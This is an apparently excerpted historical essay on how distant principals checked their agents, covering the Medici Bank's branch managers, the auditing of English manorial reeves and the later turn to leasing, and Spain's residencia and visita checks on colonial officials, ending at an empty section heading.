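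In 1478 Lorenzo gave notice to end the partnership and sent an agent named Ricasoli to audit the books. Portinari had always maintained that his doubtful loans were worth their full value, so in the settlement he had to accept them at that value. The Medici lost more than 70,000 florins on Bruges and the London debts it had taken over. That figure probably includes some of the 51,533 florins lost in London, but the true loss was probably higher because most of the branch's assets are counted at book value. In 1451 the Medici had 69,307 florins invested in all their branches and workshops combined.

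Portinari did not end up with the money the Medici lost, most of which had gone to the duke. He failed to start a bank of his own and died a pauper in 1501, in a hospital that one of his ancestors had founded. His son refused the inheritance for fear of the debts that came with it.

### Lionetto de' Rossi's accounts at Lyons

Lionetto de' Rossi, the manager at Lyons, hid his bad debts. He greatly overstated how many of his borrowers were likely to repay, and he borrowed from other banks, which made his profits look bigger than they were.

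Branch managers had a reason to hide bad loans, because they took a share of the profit and drew up the accounts themselves. Suppose a branch earns 8,000 florins in a year but has made loans of 5,000 that nobody will repay. The real profit is 3,000, and a manager with a fifth of it should get 600. If he reports that the loans are sound, he gets 1,600. The partners in Florence see an excellent year and leave him alone.

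The balance sheet of 1467 gives an idea of how hard such a report was to check from Florence. Nobles and senior clergy owed the Lyons branch about 18,600 scudi, more than the partners' capital. The branch had set aside 719 scudi to cover all its doubtful loans and some unpaid salaries. A clerk had noted next to each debt when to expect payment, and some notes were as vague as "will pay sooner or later". If half of the nobles' and clergy's debts had gone bad, the loss would have wiped out the year's profit. Someone who knew the borrowers might have been able to tell whether 719 scudi was enough, but most of the people who knew them worked for the branch.

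De' Rossi's accounts were fraudulent, but he seems to have started the fraud to hide incompetence. If all he took was his share of the exaggerated profits, he gained only a fraction of what the branch lost. The loans were already bad, but the deception kept the Medici from stopping him before he made more of them. Sassetti discovered the problem very late, and only his great efforts kept the branch from failing.

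### Why nobody stopped them

The general manager in Florence was supposed to go through each branch's accounts debt by debt and pick out the borrowers who were late or insolvent. Under Sassetti's predecessors, a careless branch manager could expect a reprimand and a summons to Florence. Sassetti gave branch managers much more freedom. He overruled Tani, who opposed Portinari's plans. He also accepted the high profits reported from Lyons without checking the books, though he was a partner there and should have been suspicious.

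Sassetti's own stake in Lyons may have made him a worse supervisor. In 1467 he was due 21.7 per cent of whatever profit the branch reported, so an exaggerated profit raised his income as well as the manager's. But he also stood to lose a lot if the branch failed, because he had 1,500 scudi of capital in it and another 5,000 on deposit under someone else's name. Inattention is at least as likely an explanation for his poor supervision. He was growing old and spent much of his time on classical learning.

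Tani appealed to Lorenzo, the bank's owner, to overrule Sassetti and limit the London branch's lending, but Lorenzo replied that he did not understand such matters. He later admitted that he had approved Portinari's schemes for the same reason. His grandfather Cosimo had also given most of his time to politics, and de Roover dates the start of the decline to Cosimo's neglect. Fazzini and colleagues think Cosimo chose good managers and kept control of strategy. Cosimo held Portinari back, which supports their view.

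The Medici had enough legal power over their managers. The six months' notice worked against Portinari, but Lorenzo used it only after the money had gone. Fazzini and colleagues blame some of the failures, Bruges above all, on the family's lack of interest in inspecting its branches. But inspection alone was not enough. Tani spent well over a year on the London branch, and it still failed, partly because the other branch managers gave him little help.

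### Bad managers or bad times

De Roover blamed poor supervision for much of the bank's fall, but he also pointed to economic conditions. English wool was becoming scarce, which hurt the northern branches of every Italian bank. The relative value of gold and silver was shifting, which was a problem for a bank that owed its depositors gold. Membership in Florence's guild of bankers fell from 71 banks in 1399 to 33 in 1460.

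Richard Goldthwaite, another historian of Florence, disagreed in 1987. He thought nobody had adequately explained these supposed economic conditions, and that the bank's decline under Lorenzo was more likely due "simply to bad management". He also objected to the guild figures, because the guilds had by then lost much of their economic role and their shrinking membership might be weak evidence about banking.

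The dates support Goldthwaite on this point. The guild lost most of those members before 1460, yet the Medici Bank was at its most profitable from 1435 to 1455. Bad times can't explain why Portinari exceeded his lending limit or why Sassetti didn't check the Lyons accounts, but they could have made these mistakes more expensive. Lyons held about 2 per cent of its assets in cash in 1467, so a branch like it had little in reserve if trade slowed and several borrowers paid late at once.

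"Bad management" can also mean bad decisions by the owners. Goldthwaite blamed Lorenzo for putting politics before business, and thought the bank had opened in Milan and Naples mainly to serve courts and aristocrats. The Milan branch opened in Cosimo's time, and the Medici chose to lend to his allies, the Sforza dukes, whose debts reached 179,000 ducats. A feckless manager there, one of Portinari's brothers, made matters worse.

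The family also spent heavily. Lorenzo calculated that its spending averaged 17,467 florins a year between 1434 and 1471, or roughly 650,000 in all. The losses at Bruges and London equalled about four years of this spending. Some of the money bought the political position that brought the bank business. But the bank would have been better able to survive Portinari's losses if the family had left more of its profits in it.

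The bank also lost its best customer, in a political conflict that no branch manager could have prevented. In 1478 members of the Pazzi, a rival banking family, took part in a plot to kill Lorenzo. Pope Sixtus IV, who was hostile to the Medici, then seized their property in Rome and repudiated his debts to them.

To help pay for the war with the Pope that followed, Lorenzo took about 53,643 florins from the inheritance of two children he was bringing up, the sons of a dead relative, Pierfrancesco de' Medici. The sum was slightly more than the whole loss in London, and he repaid only part of it. He later took public money as well, including some from a fund that paid for dowries. In these cases Lorenzo was managing other people's property, and his conduct was a clearer example of capture than most of what his branch managers did to him.

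Machiavelli wrote some decades later that Lorenzo's agents ran his affairs as if he were a prince and used up most of his private fortune, so that he had to ask his country for large sums. It was convenient for Machiavelli to blame the agents, because he was writing for a Medici patron.

In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy, and the Florentines expelled Lorenzo's son Piero. A mob burned the bank's head office. A rival firm took over the Lyons branch, and the Rome manager took over what was left of his branch, which owed more than it was owed. The expulsion ended the bank, which would probably have gone bankrupt soon anyway.

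The mob also destroyed most of the account books. The partners recorded their true profits in private ledgers they called secret books, but the three that survive from the head office stop in 1451, well before the failures. Tax returns are little help, because the partners lied in them. Much of the evidence against Portinari comes from memoranda Lorenzo wrote while trying to recover his money.

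## How did medieval lords check their reeves, and why did they turn to leasing?

In the Medici bank's last decades, hardly anyone checked the accounts that its branch managers drew up. Two centuries earlier, English lords had developed a stricter system for checking the reeve, a villager who ran the lord's farm on a manor. The lord could seldom be there himself. The bishop of Winchester, for example, had about 60 properties between London and Somerset (Salter 2026, *Risk and Value in Medieval Leases*). On estates like his, the lord typically farmed a quarter to a third of the land, called the demesne, for his own benefit, and tenants worked the rest.

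### Why lords began to farm for themselves

In the twelfth century most great lords leased out their manors for fixed payments. Between 1180 and 1220 the prices of corn and livestock doubled or trebled (Harvey 1973, *The English Inflation of 1180–1220*). A fixed rent of £20 then bought half as much or less, and the lessee kept the gain from higher prices, as Irish middlemen later did. So lords took their manors back and sold the produce themselves.

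Harvey's explanation dominated the subject for a quarter of a century, but *The English Economy in the Age of Magna Carta* describes opinion as now in flux. Rising prices gave lords a reason to end old leases, but the lords could have let the land again at a higher rent. Pribyl (2017), in *The Keeping of Agricultural Records in Late Medieval England*, also points out that direct farming was much more widespread in England than on the Continent. English lords may have found it easier to hold a distant manager to account. Licht (2017) sees the growth of agents' legal duty to account as a response to owners' lack of information, and connects it with the move to direct farming.

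### The officers and what they could take

A steward supervised all the lord's manors and visited each two or three times a year. Under him, a bailiff, usually a paid outsider, managed one or more manors. The reeve directed the daily work and often collected the rents. He was normally a villein, an unfree tenant who owed the lord labour, and the other villeins elected him. Auditors examined the accounts after the farming year ended at Michaelmas, 29 September.

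Much of what we know about reeves' frauds comes from thirteenth-century manuals. In 1890 Lamond and Cunningham published several of them in *Walter of Henley's Husbandry*, including one by Walter, a former bailiff, and an anonymous *Husbandry*. Another manual, the *Seneschaucie*, translated by Lamond, probably dates from the early 1270s. The manuals were written for lords, lawyers and auditors, so they are better evidence of what auditors looked for than of how often they found it.

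Grain was the easiest thing to hide. A heaped bushel holds more than a level one. Walter reckoned that four heaped measures from a large bushel would make five level ones, so a reeve who took in 100 heaped bushels from the threshers and accounted for 100 level ones would have 25 left over. Threshers could also carry grain away in their boots and pockets. A shepherd could sell or eat a sheep and hand in the skin as proof that it had died, so the *Seneschaucie* told bailiffs to inspect dead animals before anyone skinned them.

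The reeve also controlled other people's labour. He could have a tenant work on the reeve's own holding and record the day as one worked for the lord, or take a bribe to excuse the tenant from work. The *Seneschaucie* required the reeve and bailiff to tally all the labour due each year, and the bailiff to stop reeves from lending out the lord's horses.

Officers could easily pad their expenses. Walter complained that they overstated what they paid and understated what they received. Some traded with the lord's money, and some hid their own debts by listing people who owed nothing as debtors. The anonymous *Husbandry* gave a way to check harvest wages. Five people could reap and bind two acres a day, so 25 people should finish 100 acres in ten days. The lord should not pay for any days the reeve claimed beyond that.

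### A reeve's account

The auditors charged the reeve with everything he should have received, starting with any debt from the previous year. They then credited him with the expenses they approved and the money he had delivered. He personally owed the difference. Historians call this charge-and-discharge accounting. The example below is invented and uses shillings (s), with 20 to the pound.

| | The reeve's version | After the audit |
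|---|---|---|
| Debt from last year | £2 | £2 |
| Rents due | £12 | £12 |
| Grain and animals sold | £10 | £10 |
| Payments from tenants excused from labour | £3 | £3 |
| Grain missing from the harvest | – | £1 10s |
| **Total charge** | **£27** | **£28 10s** |
| Expenses | £9 | £8 |
| Money delivered to the lord | £15 | £15 |
| **Total discharge** | **£24** | **£23** |
| **The reeve owes** | **£3** | **£5 10s** |

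The auditors have refused £1 of the expenses and charged the reeve for grain they think he should have had. The £5 10s debt doesn't prove theft. If tenants haven't paid £2 of their rent, the reeve owes that too unless the auditors excuse him. The account also doesn't show whether the manor made a profit, because £2 of the charge comes from an earlier year.

Lancaster University reproduces the end of a real account. The reeve, Thomas Skayfe, had receipts of £18 10s 3d and had delivered £16 18s 1d to the lord's receiver, so he owed 32s 2d. The clerk then added 7s 8d from a manor court and allowed 2s for collecting it. This leaves 37s 10d, though the clerk wrote 37s 9d. The clerk charged the balance to the receiver, who had to answer for it in his own account.

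Lords had good reason to want an unfree reeve. Walter advised choosing one from the lord's own men, because the lord could recover losses from him. According to the *Husbandry*, if the reeve could not pay, the villeins who had elected him had to make up the rest, which gave them a reason to watch him.

Under the honesty condition, dismissal was a weak threat to a reeve, because the pay was modest and some villagers paid to avoid the job. Making him repay what the auditors caught him taking was not enough either, since they would miss some of it. The lord also had to fine him, or find a way to charge him without catching him taking anything.

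### How much grain should there have been?

Auditors could check a reeve by setting an expected yield. The *Husbandry* reckoned that barley should return eight times the seed, rye seven, peas and beans six, wheat five and oats four. In the invented account, the reeve sowed 20 quarters of wheat (a quarter was eight bushels) and should have harvested 100. He reported 94, so the auditors charged him for six quarters at 5s each. They recorded such shortfalls as "sold at the audit", as if the reeve had bought the missing grain from the lord. In Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27298* (2017), an account for Morden, a Westminster Abbey manor, has the same phrase beside 18d of dairy produce.

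A fixed target made the reeve something like a tenant. If the target was 100 quarters of wheat and the harvest came to 120, he might keep the extra 20. If it came to 80, he owed for the missing 20, even if hail had flattened the crop. The *Husbandry* noted that the lord would lose in good years and the reeve in bad ones. It recommended instead that the lord put a trusted man in charge of the threshing and keep a separate count for each stack.

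Oseney Abbey, near Oxford, had its officials estimate the harvest before most of the threshing began. Postles prints their early fourteenth-century figures for eleven manors in *Estimates of Harvest on Oseney Abbey Manors*. The officials estimated the grain in each stack from the stack's size. A rule from the period put a stack of wheat 30 feet wide, 15 feet long and 10 feet high at about 40 quarters. At Fulwell they also counted 20 quarters of grain already sown as seed. A reeve who later reported much less than the estimate would have had to explain the difference.

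Reeves could explain poor figures if someone vouched for them. At Morden in 1304–05, the reeve's costs included 5s for steel, with a note that the bailiff had testified to the high price of iron. Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27337* (2017), the account for 1357–58, records that the watermill brought in only 22s 6d because it had stood idle, and that a witness confirmed this was not the reeve's fault.

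This was little protection if the bailiff and the reeve were cheating together. The *Seneschaucie* therefore recommended that auditors visit every manor and hear complaints from anyone there against any officer, including the steward. It said the steward should answer to the auditors too, because nobody should judge his own conduct. Not every lord followed this advice. The archbishop of Canterbury's steward was one of the auditors at Lambeth, according to *The Kilwardby Survey of 1273-4*.

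### Were reeves honest, and were they any good?

Chaucer put a dishonest reeve in the *Canterbury Tales* in the late fourteenth century. The reeve has managed his lord's farm since the lord was twenty, and no auditor can get the better of him. He knows every trick of the bailiffs and herdsmen, and they fear him. He has quietly grown rich, and he lends his lord the lord's own goods and gets thanks and a coat in return. We can't infer from satire how many reeves stole, but Chaucer evidently expected his audience to recognise the type and to believe that a clever reeve could pass an audit every year.

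It is hard to tell from the surviving accounts whether a reeve was honest. Merton Historical Society's *WAM 27319* (2017) records that Richard Edward, the reeve at Morden, owed 52s 1d from the year before when he accounted for the autumn of 1345, and that a salaried manager took over at Christmas. Edward may have been cheating, or he may have failed to collect rents from poor neighbours. Harvey also studied Cuxham, an Oxfordshire manor of Merton College, where Robert Oldman served as reeve for 38 years until he died in 1349. The fellows must have thought him honest, or at least better than any replacement they could find.

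Some accounts ended with the lord owing the manager money because approved spending had exceeded receipts. Christopher Noke, a historian of accounting, examined these balances, and Dobie (2011), in *Accounting, Management and Control at Durham Cathedral Priory c. 1250-c. 1420*, lists one at Pittington in 1309–10. If a villein could pay the manor's bills himself, he must have had another source of money. This could have been hidden profits from the manor, but it could also have been his own farm or credit from suppliers who were still waiting for payment.

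Dobie found that Durham's monks prepared their accounts carefully, and rejected the general claim that such accounts were careless and inaccurate. But a careful clerk could still record a false harvest figure if the reeve gave him one.

The case for reeves' skill is stronger. In *Decision-Making in Medieval Agriculture*, Stone argues that fourteenth-century farmers made decisions as rationally as people do today. Much of his evidence comes from Wisbech Barton, a demesne farm of the bishop of Ely. He found that reeves put more labour and money into the land when grain prices were high, so yields tended to rise and fall with prices. A low yield could therefore result from a good decision, and an auditor who charged the reeve for it would have been punishing him for avoiding wasteful spending.

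Mate observes in *Medieval Agrarian Practices* that the manuals told lords how to stop reeves from cheating but not how thickly to sow or whether to plant legumes. A lord who wanted his land farmed well had to leave a good deal to the reeve.

### Why lords went back to leasing

The Black Death reached England in 1348, and the population eventually fell by perhaps 40 per cent or more. Labour became scarce and wages rose. By the 1360s carpenters on several of the bishop of Winchester's manors were earning 4d a day, though a law of 1351 had set the limit at 3d. But most of the great estates leased out their demesnes only a generation or two after the plague, between about 1380 and 1420.

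Munro (2012), in *The Late Medieval Decline of English Demesne Agriculture*, attributes lords' delay in leasing to high grain prices. On Munro's index, where 100 is the average for 1451–75, grain stood at 101 just before and during the plague and rose to 150 in the late 1360s, which helped lords to pay higher wages. Grain then fell to 83 in the late 1380s, while wages stayed high. Munro attributes this fall to a shortage of gold and silver coin across Europe, because the decline in population cannot explain why prices first rose for decades. Others have argued that lords put off leasing by forcing villeins to work more, but Munro finds this hard to prove on a large scale.

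Suppose a demesne sells grain for £40 a year and spends £28, of which £6 goes on supervision and on whatever the reeve steals. The lord clears £12. Between the late 1360s and the early 1420s, grain prices fell by 37 per cent. If the harvest and the costs stay the same, sales drop to about £25 and the lord loses about £3. He would now do better to lease the land at any rent, although the reeve steals no more than before. If supervision and theft had cost nothing, he would still have cleared about £3, so once prices had fallen, those costs could determine whether he leased.

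A tenant could often get more from the same land than a lord could. Salter cites studies suggesting that peasant farming was around 10 per cent more productive than large-scale farming by lords. A tenant's family supplied much of the labour and needed no reeve to watch it. Some lords also had their own reasons for wanting a steady income. Bishop Wykeham of Winchester was paying for Winchester College and New College, Oxford, and one historian thought this expense changed the estate's priorities as much as the plague did.

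Winchester gave up direct management gradually. Of the leases Salter studied there, 18 ended with the bishop taking the land back, which suggests that he still thought it worth supervising a reeve if the rent was poor. But he never took land back after 1433, even when grain prices rose almost to their old peak in the late 1430s. By then the estate may have lost the means to farm for itself, or its managers may have doubted that the high prices would last.

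### The reeve becomes the tenant

On 12 of the Winchester manors, the first leaseholder was a former reeve of the same manor. These men knew what the land could produce, and perhaps how much of the produce had been left out of the accounts.

William Cuppere, the reeve of Crawley in Hampshire, took a twelve-year lease in 1407–08. He promised 60 quarters of wheat a year, or 50 when the price was above 6s 8d a quarter, as well as barley and oats. He kept any surplus, while the bishop went on paying for the ploughs and the harvest. Four other men stood surety for him. Of the harvests recorded since 1389, only 3 of 13 for wheat, 2 of 14 for barley and 1 of 14 for oats would have met these terms.

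Cuppere fell short of the target, and after seven years he owed £10 8s 6d and the bishop took the farm back. If earlier reeves had been hiding a great deal of grain, he should have met the target easily, so his failure is some evidence that the old harvest figures were roughly accurate. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that he and his sureties had expected to pay the debt, since otherwise he could have sold the grain and let the arrears grow.

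The second lease, in 1449, is harder to reconcile with honest accounts. Growing grain had mostly lost the bishop money, partly because the harvest had cost exactly £5 6s 9½d every year for a long time after 1430, whatever the size of the crop. Salter thinks this had become a customary payment to the villagers, but it could also have been a padded claim that auditors had stopped questioning. Will Sely, another former reeve, then agreed to pay £6 13s 4d a year and cover all the costs himself, and he held the lease for 15 years. He must have expected a profit that the accounts did not show. He could have made it by farming better and using cheaper labour, or by keeping grain that reeves had once kept secretly.

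The lease ended disputes over heaped bushels and harvest wages, because those losses now fell on the tenant. It also gave the lord new worries. A tenant with only a few years left had little reason to manure fields or mend barns for his successor. At Crawley the tenant also had the use of the bishop's seed corn, horses and oxen, which he had to return when the lease ended. Longer leases gave tenants more reason to invest. First leases at Winchester were commonly for 6, 9 or 12 years, and some renewals ran for 20 or 40. Leasing also left the bishop without a yearly record of Crawley's farming costs, which made it harder to judge what the next lease should be worth.

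The rent at Crawley stayed at £6 13s 4d for more than 70 years, and two more Cupperes, John and Henry, held the lease until about 1525. Prices were mostly flat in the fifteenth century, so a fixed rent cost the bishop little. When prices began to rise again in the sixteenth century, lords with long leases still to run were in the same position as the Irish landlords of Young's day.

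## Did inspections and trials keep Spain's colonial officials honest?

An English lord could send auditors to his manors every autumn, but Spain's kings had to check officials on the other side of an ocean. From the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, they ruled much of the Americas through viceroys, about eleven high courts called audiencias, and some 330 provincial governors. The audiencias also helped to govern, and the governors collected taxes and judged cases. In 1621 the president of the Council of the Indies, which oversaw the colonies from Spain, admitted to the king that these officials did not seem to be doing their duty. He saw no way to learn the truth except to send inspectors, because the colonies were so far away and the Council depended so heavily on reports. Sánchez Bella's *Eficacia de la Visita en Indias* prints this letter and many of the inspectors' own letters.

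As the owner of a distant revenue, the king was much like an absentee landlord, but he also made the law and owed his subjects justice. Many governors forced Indigenous villagers to buy goods at inflated prices, a practice called *repartimiento*. The money came from the villagers, so the governor captured royal income only if the crown could have collected that money itself, or if the villagers could then no longer pay their taxes. Whether or not the crown lost income, the king had failed in his duty to give the villagers justice. Spain's two main checks on its officials, the residencia and the visita, were supposed to protect both the king's revenue and his subjects.

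### The trial at the end of a term

The residencia was a trial that an official faced on leaving his post, whether or not anyone suspected him. It came from Castile, where a thirteenth-century law code required judges to stay in place for fifty days after their term to answer complaints, and to provide guarantors that they would. The first American trial took place in 1501. In Castile the residencia applied almost only to town governors and magistrates, but in America even viceroys faced it. Heredia López (2022) reviews the research on the residencia in *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen*.

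A judge arrived with a commission, notified the official, and posted notices of when and where he would hear complaints. In the secret part of the trial, he asked witnesses a prepared list of questions. In the public part, anyone with a grievance could bring a claim. The judge then drew up charges, heard the defence, passed sentence and assessed the costs. *El Juicio de Residencia Virreinal como medio de control político*, Lozano Serna's study of eighteenth-century viceroys, describes much the same stages. The Council of the Indies reviewed sentences on senior officials, while the local audiencia had to confirm a guilty verdict on a provincial governor. Normally the official could not leave the district or take another post until the trial ended, though by the eighteenth century viceroys could go home before then.

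In theory, trying officials at the end of their terms solved a problem that East India Company directors never solved, because a fine at that point could take back what an official stole in his last year as well as his first.

In practice, the judge was often the official's successor, who would be tried by his own successor a few years later. Andújar, Feros and Ponce, three historians whom Heredia López quotes, describe the usual suspicion that judges were lenient so that their own successors would be lenient with them. But they think the most important reason to doubt the residencia is that judges and officials so often settled privately. Successors could also be too harsh, and making them judges caused serious tension between incoming and outgoing governors in the province of Quito.

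The judge's pay was another problem. Castilian law allowed thirty days for a trial, but many took longer, and writers of the time blamed judges and clerks who earned more the longer a trial lasted.

### The inspection in mid-career

Audiencia judges served for life or until the crown promoted them, so the residencia, a trial at the end of an official's term, might come decades too late. The crown instead relied on the visita, an inspection of officials who were still in office. A jurist of the period called the visita a secret and extraordinary trial, and the residencia a public and regular one. The king and the Council of the Indies ordered each visita and chose the inspector, usually a jurist from Castile and sometimes a bishop or an inquisitor. He might examine one official or every court and treasury in a territory. Even a viceroy could not normally sentence an audiencia judge. The inspector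 gathered evidence and drew up charges, and the Council usually gave the verdict some years later.

Inspectors could uncover a great deal. When Briviesca de Muñatones inspected the Lima audiencia between 1560 and 1563, he heard hundreds of witnesses and brought 72 accusations against the judges (Angeli 2013, *¿Buenos e rectos jueces?*). But the accused usually kept their posts during the inquiry, and witnesses knew that these officials might still be there after the inspector left. In 1607 Diego Landeras de Velasco wrote from Mexico that nobody came to him willingly and that those he summoned tried not to be seen. In 1581 a friar in what is now Colombia had proposed suspending all the officials and sending them out of the district before the inquiry began. But the Council wanted the courts to stay open, and it generally required serious grounds before an inspector could suspend a judge.

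Some officials fought back against inspectors. Juan Bautista de Monzón, who went to inspect the audiencia in Bogotá around 1580, suspended its president and jailed a judge. The audiencia then arrested Monzón and held him for eleven months, unable to write to Spain, until a new inspector freed him. Monzón himself had sold up to a hundred horse-loads of merchandise and married his son into a local landholding family, and the Council eventually suspended him from office for eight years and fined him 4,000 ducats.

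### The inspection of Quito

The historian John Leddy Phelan studied at length the inspection of Quito, where Antonio de Morga was president of the audiencia from 1615 to 1636. The inspector, Juan de Mañozca, came from the Inquisition in Lima. He banished Morga and several of the judges from the city, later changed this to house arrest, and jailed the crown's attorney. In 1627 the crown ordered Mañozca to give up the inspection, but he still went on to become archbishop of Mexico.

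The case continued after Mañozca's recall, and in 1636 the Council found Morga guilty on 56 charges, some of them for ignoring the audiencia's rules and procedures. It fined him 31,300 ducats and suspended him from office for six years, but he had died earlier that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Morga Sánchez Garay y López, Antonio de (1559–1636)*. The suspension therefore had no effect on him, and he had kept the presidency for about nine years after the recall.

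The inspection lasted thirteen years and cost 66,878 pesos, by Phelan's figures. Morga's fine came to about 43,000 pesos, at nearly 1.4 silver pesos to the ducat. Even if the crown collected all of it from his heirs, the fine would have covered only about two-thirds of the cost, though other officials may have paid fines too. The inspector's salary came out of the fines first and out of the treasury only as a last resort. This saved the crown money but also gave inspectors a reason to find people guilty.

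Phelan saw Morga as more than a thief. According to *The Kingdom of Quito in the Seventeenth Century* (1967), Southern Affairs' summary of his book, Phelan thought Morga was fighting officials in Lima and Spain to win Quito more autonomy and more control over its growing textile trade. Some of what the Council punished may therefore have been disobedience that benefited Quito.

### How often did officials pay for misconduct?

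By Sánchez Bella's provisional count, inspections in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries led the Council to suspend 35 audiencia judges and crown attorneys, dismiss 8, transfer 2 and have 2 executed. In *Corruption and the Value of Public Office* (2018), the political scientist Jenny Guardado used biographical dictionaries to trace how 155 audiencia judges left office between 1687 and 1751. The crown removed 26 of them, or 17 per cent, for disciplinary reasons.

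Some officials suffered badly after inspections. After a sixteenth-century inspection of Quito, one judge owed 9,000 ducats and could never hold royal office again, and another ended up begging. But the Council of the Indies often relented. In 1572 it suspended two judges in Mexico for twelve years, but both were back at work by 1575.

The residencia convicted fewer people. The historian José Ignacio Fortea examined 1,394 trials of town governors in Castile between 1558 and 1658 and found that the vast majority of the governors passed. Even a bad verdict did not always end a man's career. The high pass rate could mean that most governors were honest, or that the trials seldom caught the dishonest ones. Evidence from late seventeenth-century Lima supports the second explanation. *Asking Witnesses About Corruptions*, a study of three audiencia judges there, found that they broke the Council's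 rules with little difficulty and that witnesses at their trials rarely said anything incriminating.

Tamar Herzog's research on Quito helps to explain why. Herzog studied the trials of 25 provincial governors and 12 members of the audiencia between 1650 and 1750. In the governors' trials, the judge picked about thirty witnesses, nearly all from the local elite. The audiencia members were usually tried by a colleague from the same court, who had made up his mind about them long before he heard a witness. Their trials took place mostly in the centre of the city, where the Spaniards lived, and the largely Indigenous rural population took no part. Hardly anyone used the public part of the trial to complain.

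Herzog concludes that these trials were rituals that kept the peace. They reminded people of the king's authority, and both the judge and the accused wanted to show him a calm, contented province. If Herzog is right, the king could learn from a clean verdict that an official got on with the leading families, but not whether he was robbing the villages.

Heredia López warns against generalizing from a few trials to a whole empire over three centuries. He also argues that verdicts are a poor measure of how well the system worked, partly because the trials gave people with grievances a way to be heard. Verdicts also don't measure how many officials behaved better because they expected a trial. The archbishop of Mexico, who inspected the audiencia there, thought in 1583 that its judges had been more careful since he announced his inspection.

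Inspections could also bring in money. In 1594 Alonso Fernández de Bonilla, the inspector of Peru, reported collecting 1,200,000 pesos, apparently from people who owed the crown for mercury, which miners used to refine silver. The crown might have recovered some of this anyway. In 1640 a viceroy put the cost of more recent inspections in Lima, Quito and what is now Bolivia at a little over 300,000 pesos. One viceroy compared inspections to the whirlwinds that blow dust and straw about a town square, and most of the people Sánchez Bella quotes, then and since, thought they cost too much and achieved too little. Sánchez Bella himself thinks historians have underrated them.

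### Selling the posts

From the 1670s the crown sold provincial governorships to pay for its European wars, and from 1687 it also sold seats on the audiencias. It had sold more than 2,600 posts by the time the sales ended in 1751, according to Guardado (2025, *Introduction*). Guardado (2017, *Development for Sale*) reports that about 83 per cent of Peru's governors between 1673 and 1752 had bought their positions.

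A provincial governorship cost about 4,000 pesos on average, or 16,000 days' wages for an Indigenous labourer. It usually lasted five years and paid about 1,000 pesos a year, so an honest governor would have had 1,000 pesos left for the whole term, before travel and living costs. Historians estimate that a governor could make between 60,000 and 150,000 pesos. The crown took a small sum in advance and let the governor keep whatever he could collect, much as an Irish landlord did when he took an entry fine from a middleman.

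If governors could count on making 60,000 pesos, buyers should have offered much more than 4,000 for the post. Perhaps only the most successful governors made that much, or governors had to share it with the merchants who supplied goods on credit. The crown may also have sold posts too cheaply, because it considered sealed offers one at a time instead of holding an auction.

Selling offices undermined the crown's checks. To dismiss a governor who had bought his post, the crown had to refund the price, which it could seldom afford. A bad residencia could keep a man out of future posts, but this mattered less to a buyer who had no career in royal service to protect. The fines were probably too small as well. If a governor could make 60,000 pesos dishonestly and had an even chance of conviction, the fine would have had to exceed 120,000 pesos to make honesty more profitable. The Council had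 fined Morga only about 43,000 pesos, though he had spent more than twenty years in a much more senior post.

The sale of audiencia seats weakened oversight further, because the audiencias supervised the governors. An audiencia judge helped choose who conducted a governor's residencia, and the audiencia could overturn the verdict or leave it unconfirmed. Of the 313 new judges who took office between 1687 and 1751, 122 had bought their seats. The crown also sold exemptions from the rules that barred judges from owning property or having family ties to other officials in their district. Some judges went into business with the governors they were supposed to supervise.

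Guardado tested whether buyers of governorships cared about this. Most judges born in Spain had earned their seats through a career in royal service, while about 80 per cent of those born in America had bought theirs. If career judges were stricter, a governorship should have been worth less when more of them sat on the local audiencia. The crown may have sent more career judges to some places than others, so instead of simply comparing places, Guardado used the changes in audiencias that followed judges' deaths. When a judge born in Spain died in office, someone born in America often took the seat, and the timing of the death had nothing to do with the value of governorships.

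The study covered 1,153 sales of 208 governorships. When the share of Spanish-born judges rose by 10 percentage points, the price of a governorship fell by about 18 per cent, although the data are consistent with anything from 5 to 31 per cent. Buyers evidently paid more where they expected weaker supervision. However, a simple comparison of prices and judges that leaves out the deaths shows almost no relationship, which Guardado attributes partly to errors in the records. Judges born in America also had more local ties, so the result may not be due only to the sale of seats. *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy* (The Journal of Politics), Guardado's summary of a later paper, reports that in Peru the effect was larger in provinces where governors could make more on the side, and uprisings were much more likely when buyers dominated the audiencia.

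Guardado's *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* also compares the prices paid for governorships in wartime and peacetime. During European wars the crown needed money badly and was less particular about whom it accepted. The paper separates provinces where governors could profit a lot from forced sales to villagers from provinces where they could not. In wartime, prices were on average 16 per cent higher in the more profitable provinces relative to the others, and these provinces attracted more buyers of low social status. Prices show only what buyers hoped to make. But provinces where wartime prices rose most also had more uprisings while the sales lasted than in the three decades afterwards, so villagers probably were worse off as a result.

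### Was some disobedience useful?

Colonial officials who received an unworkable order could reply "I obey but do not execute" and ask the king to reconsider. In a 1960 article, Phelan argued that such flexibility made the empire governable. The crown gave its officials so many conflicting instructions that they could not follow them all. Having to choose let them adapt the law to local conditions. Since they had always broken some rule, the crown could also punish them if they went too far. The historian José María García Marín thinks the crown deliberately avoided making the residencia too strict because harsher trials would have antagonised officials and caused unrest.

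Overlapping authority could also have given the king more information, since viceroys, judges, bishops and inspectors all wrote to Spain about one another. But he often couldn't tell which of them was lying. Álvaro de Ibarra, who inspected Peru in the 1660s, complained that people sent the Council forged letters and that corrupt officials had as many friends there as honest officials did.

Phelan's argument helps to explain how Spain held its empire for three centuries with few troops and slow ships, but it is less convincing as a defence of officials' honesty. A king who mainly wanted peace and a steady revenue could tolerate a good deal of theft, especially when his subjects bore most of the cost. After 1670 the crown also sold offices that gave their buyers the opportunity to steal.

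### The Bourbon reforms

The Bourbon kings, who had inherited the Spanish throne in 1700, stopped selling posts in 1751. But the crown had sold so many in advance that buyers were still governing Peruvian provinces in the 1770s. The crown legalised the forced sales to villagers instead of ending them. It did not raise governors' pay, though Cornwallis later did so for the East India Company's officials in Bengal. In 1754 José de Carvajal, a member of the Council of the Indies, proposed changes to the law to stop abuses in the residencia, but the king ignored his proposals.

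The crown still used inspectors. José de Gálvez in Mexico and José Antonio de Areche in Peru found so much graft that they feared Spain might lose these territories. Wider reforms followed in the 1780s. Tax revenue rose, but at the local level the crown mostly gave the governors a new title, subdelegate, and left them with many of the same reasons to squeeze the villagers. The crown did not make even this change in Guatemala and what is now Ecuador, where governors of the old kind kept arriving until the nineteenth century.

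## How did long-distance merchants keep distant agents from cheating?

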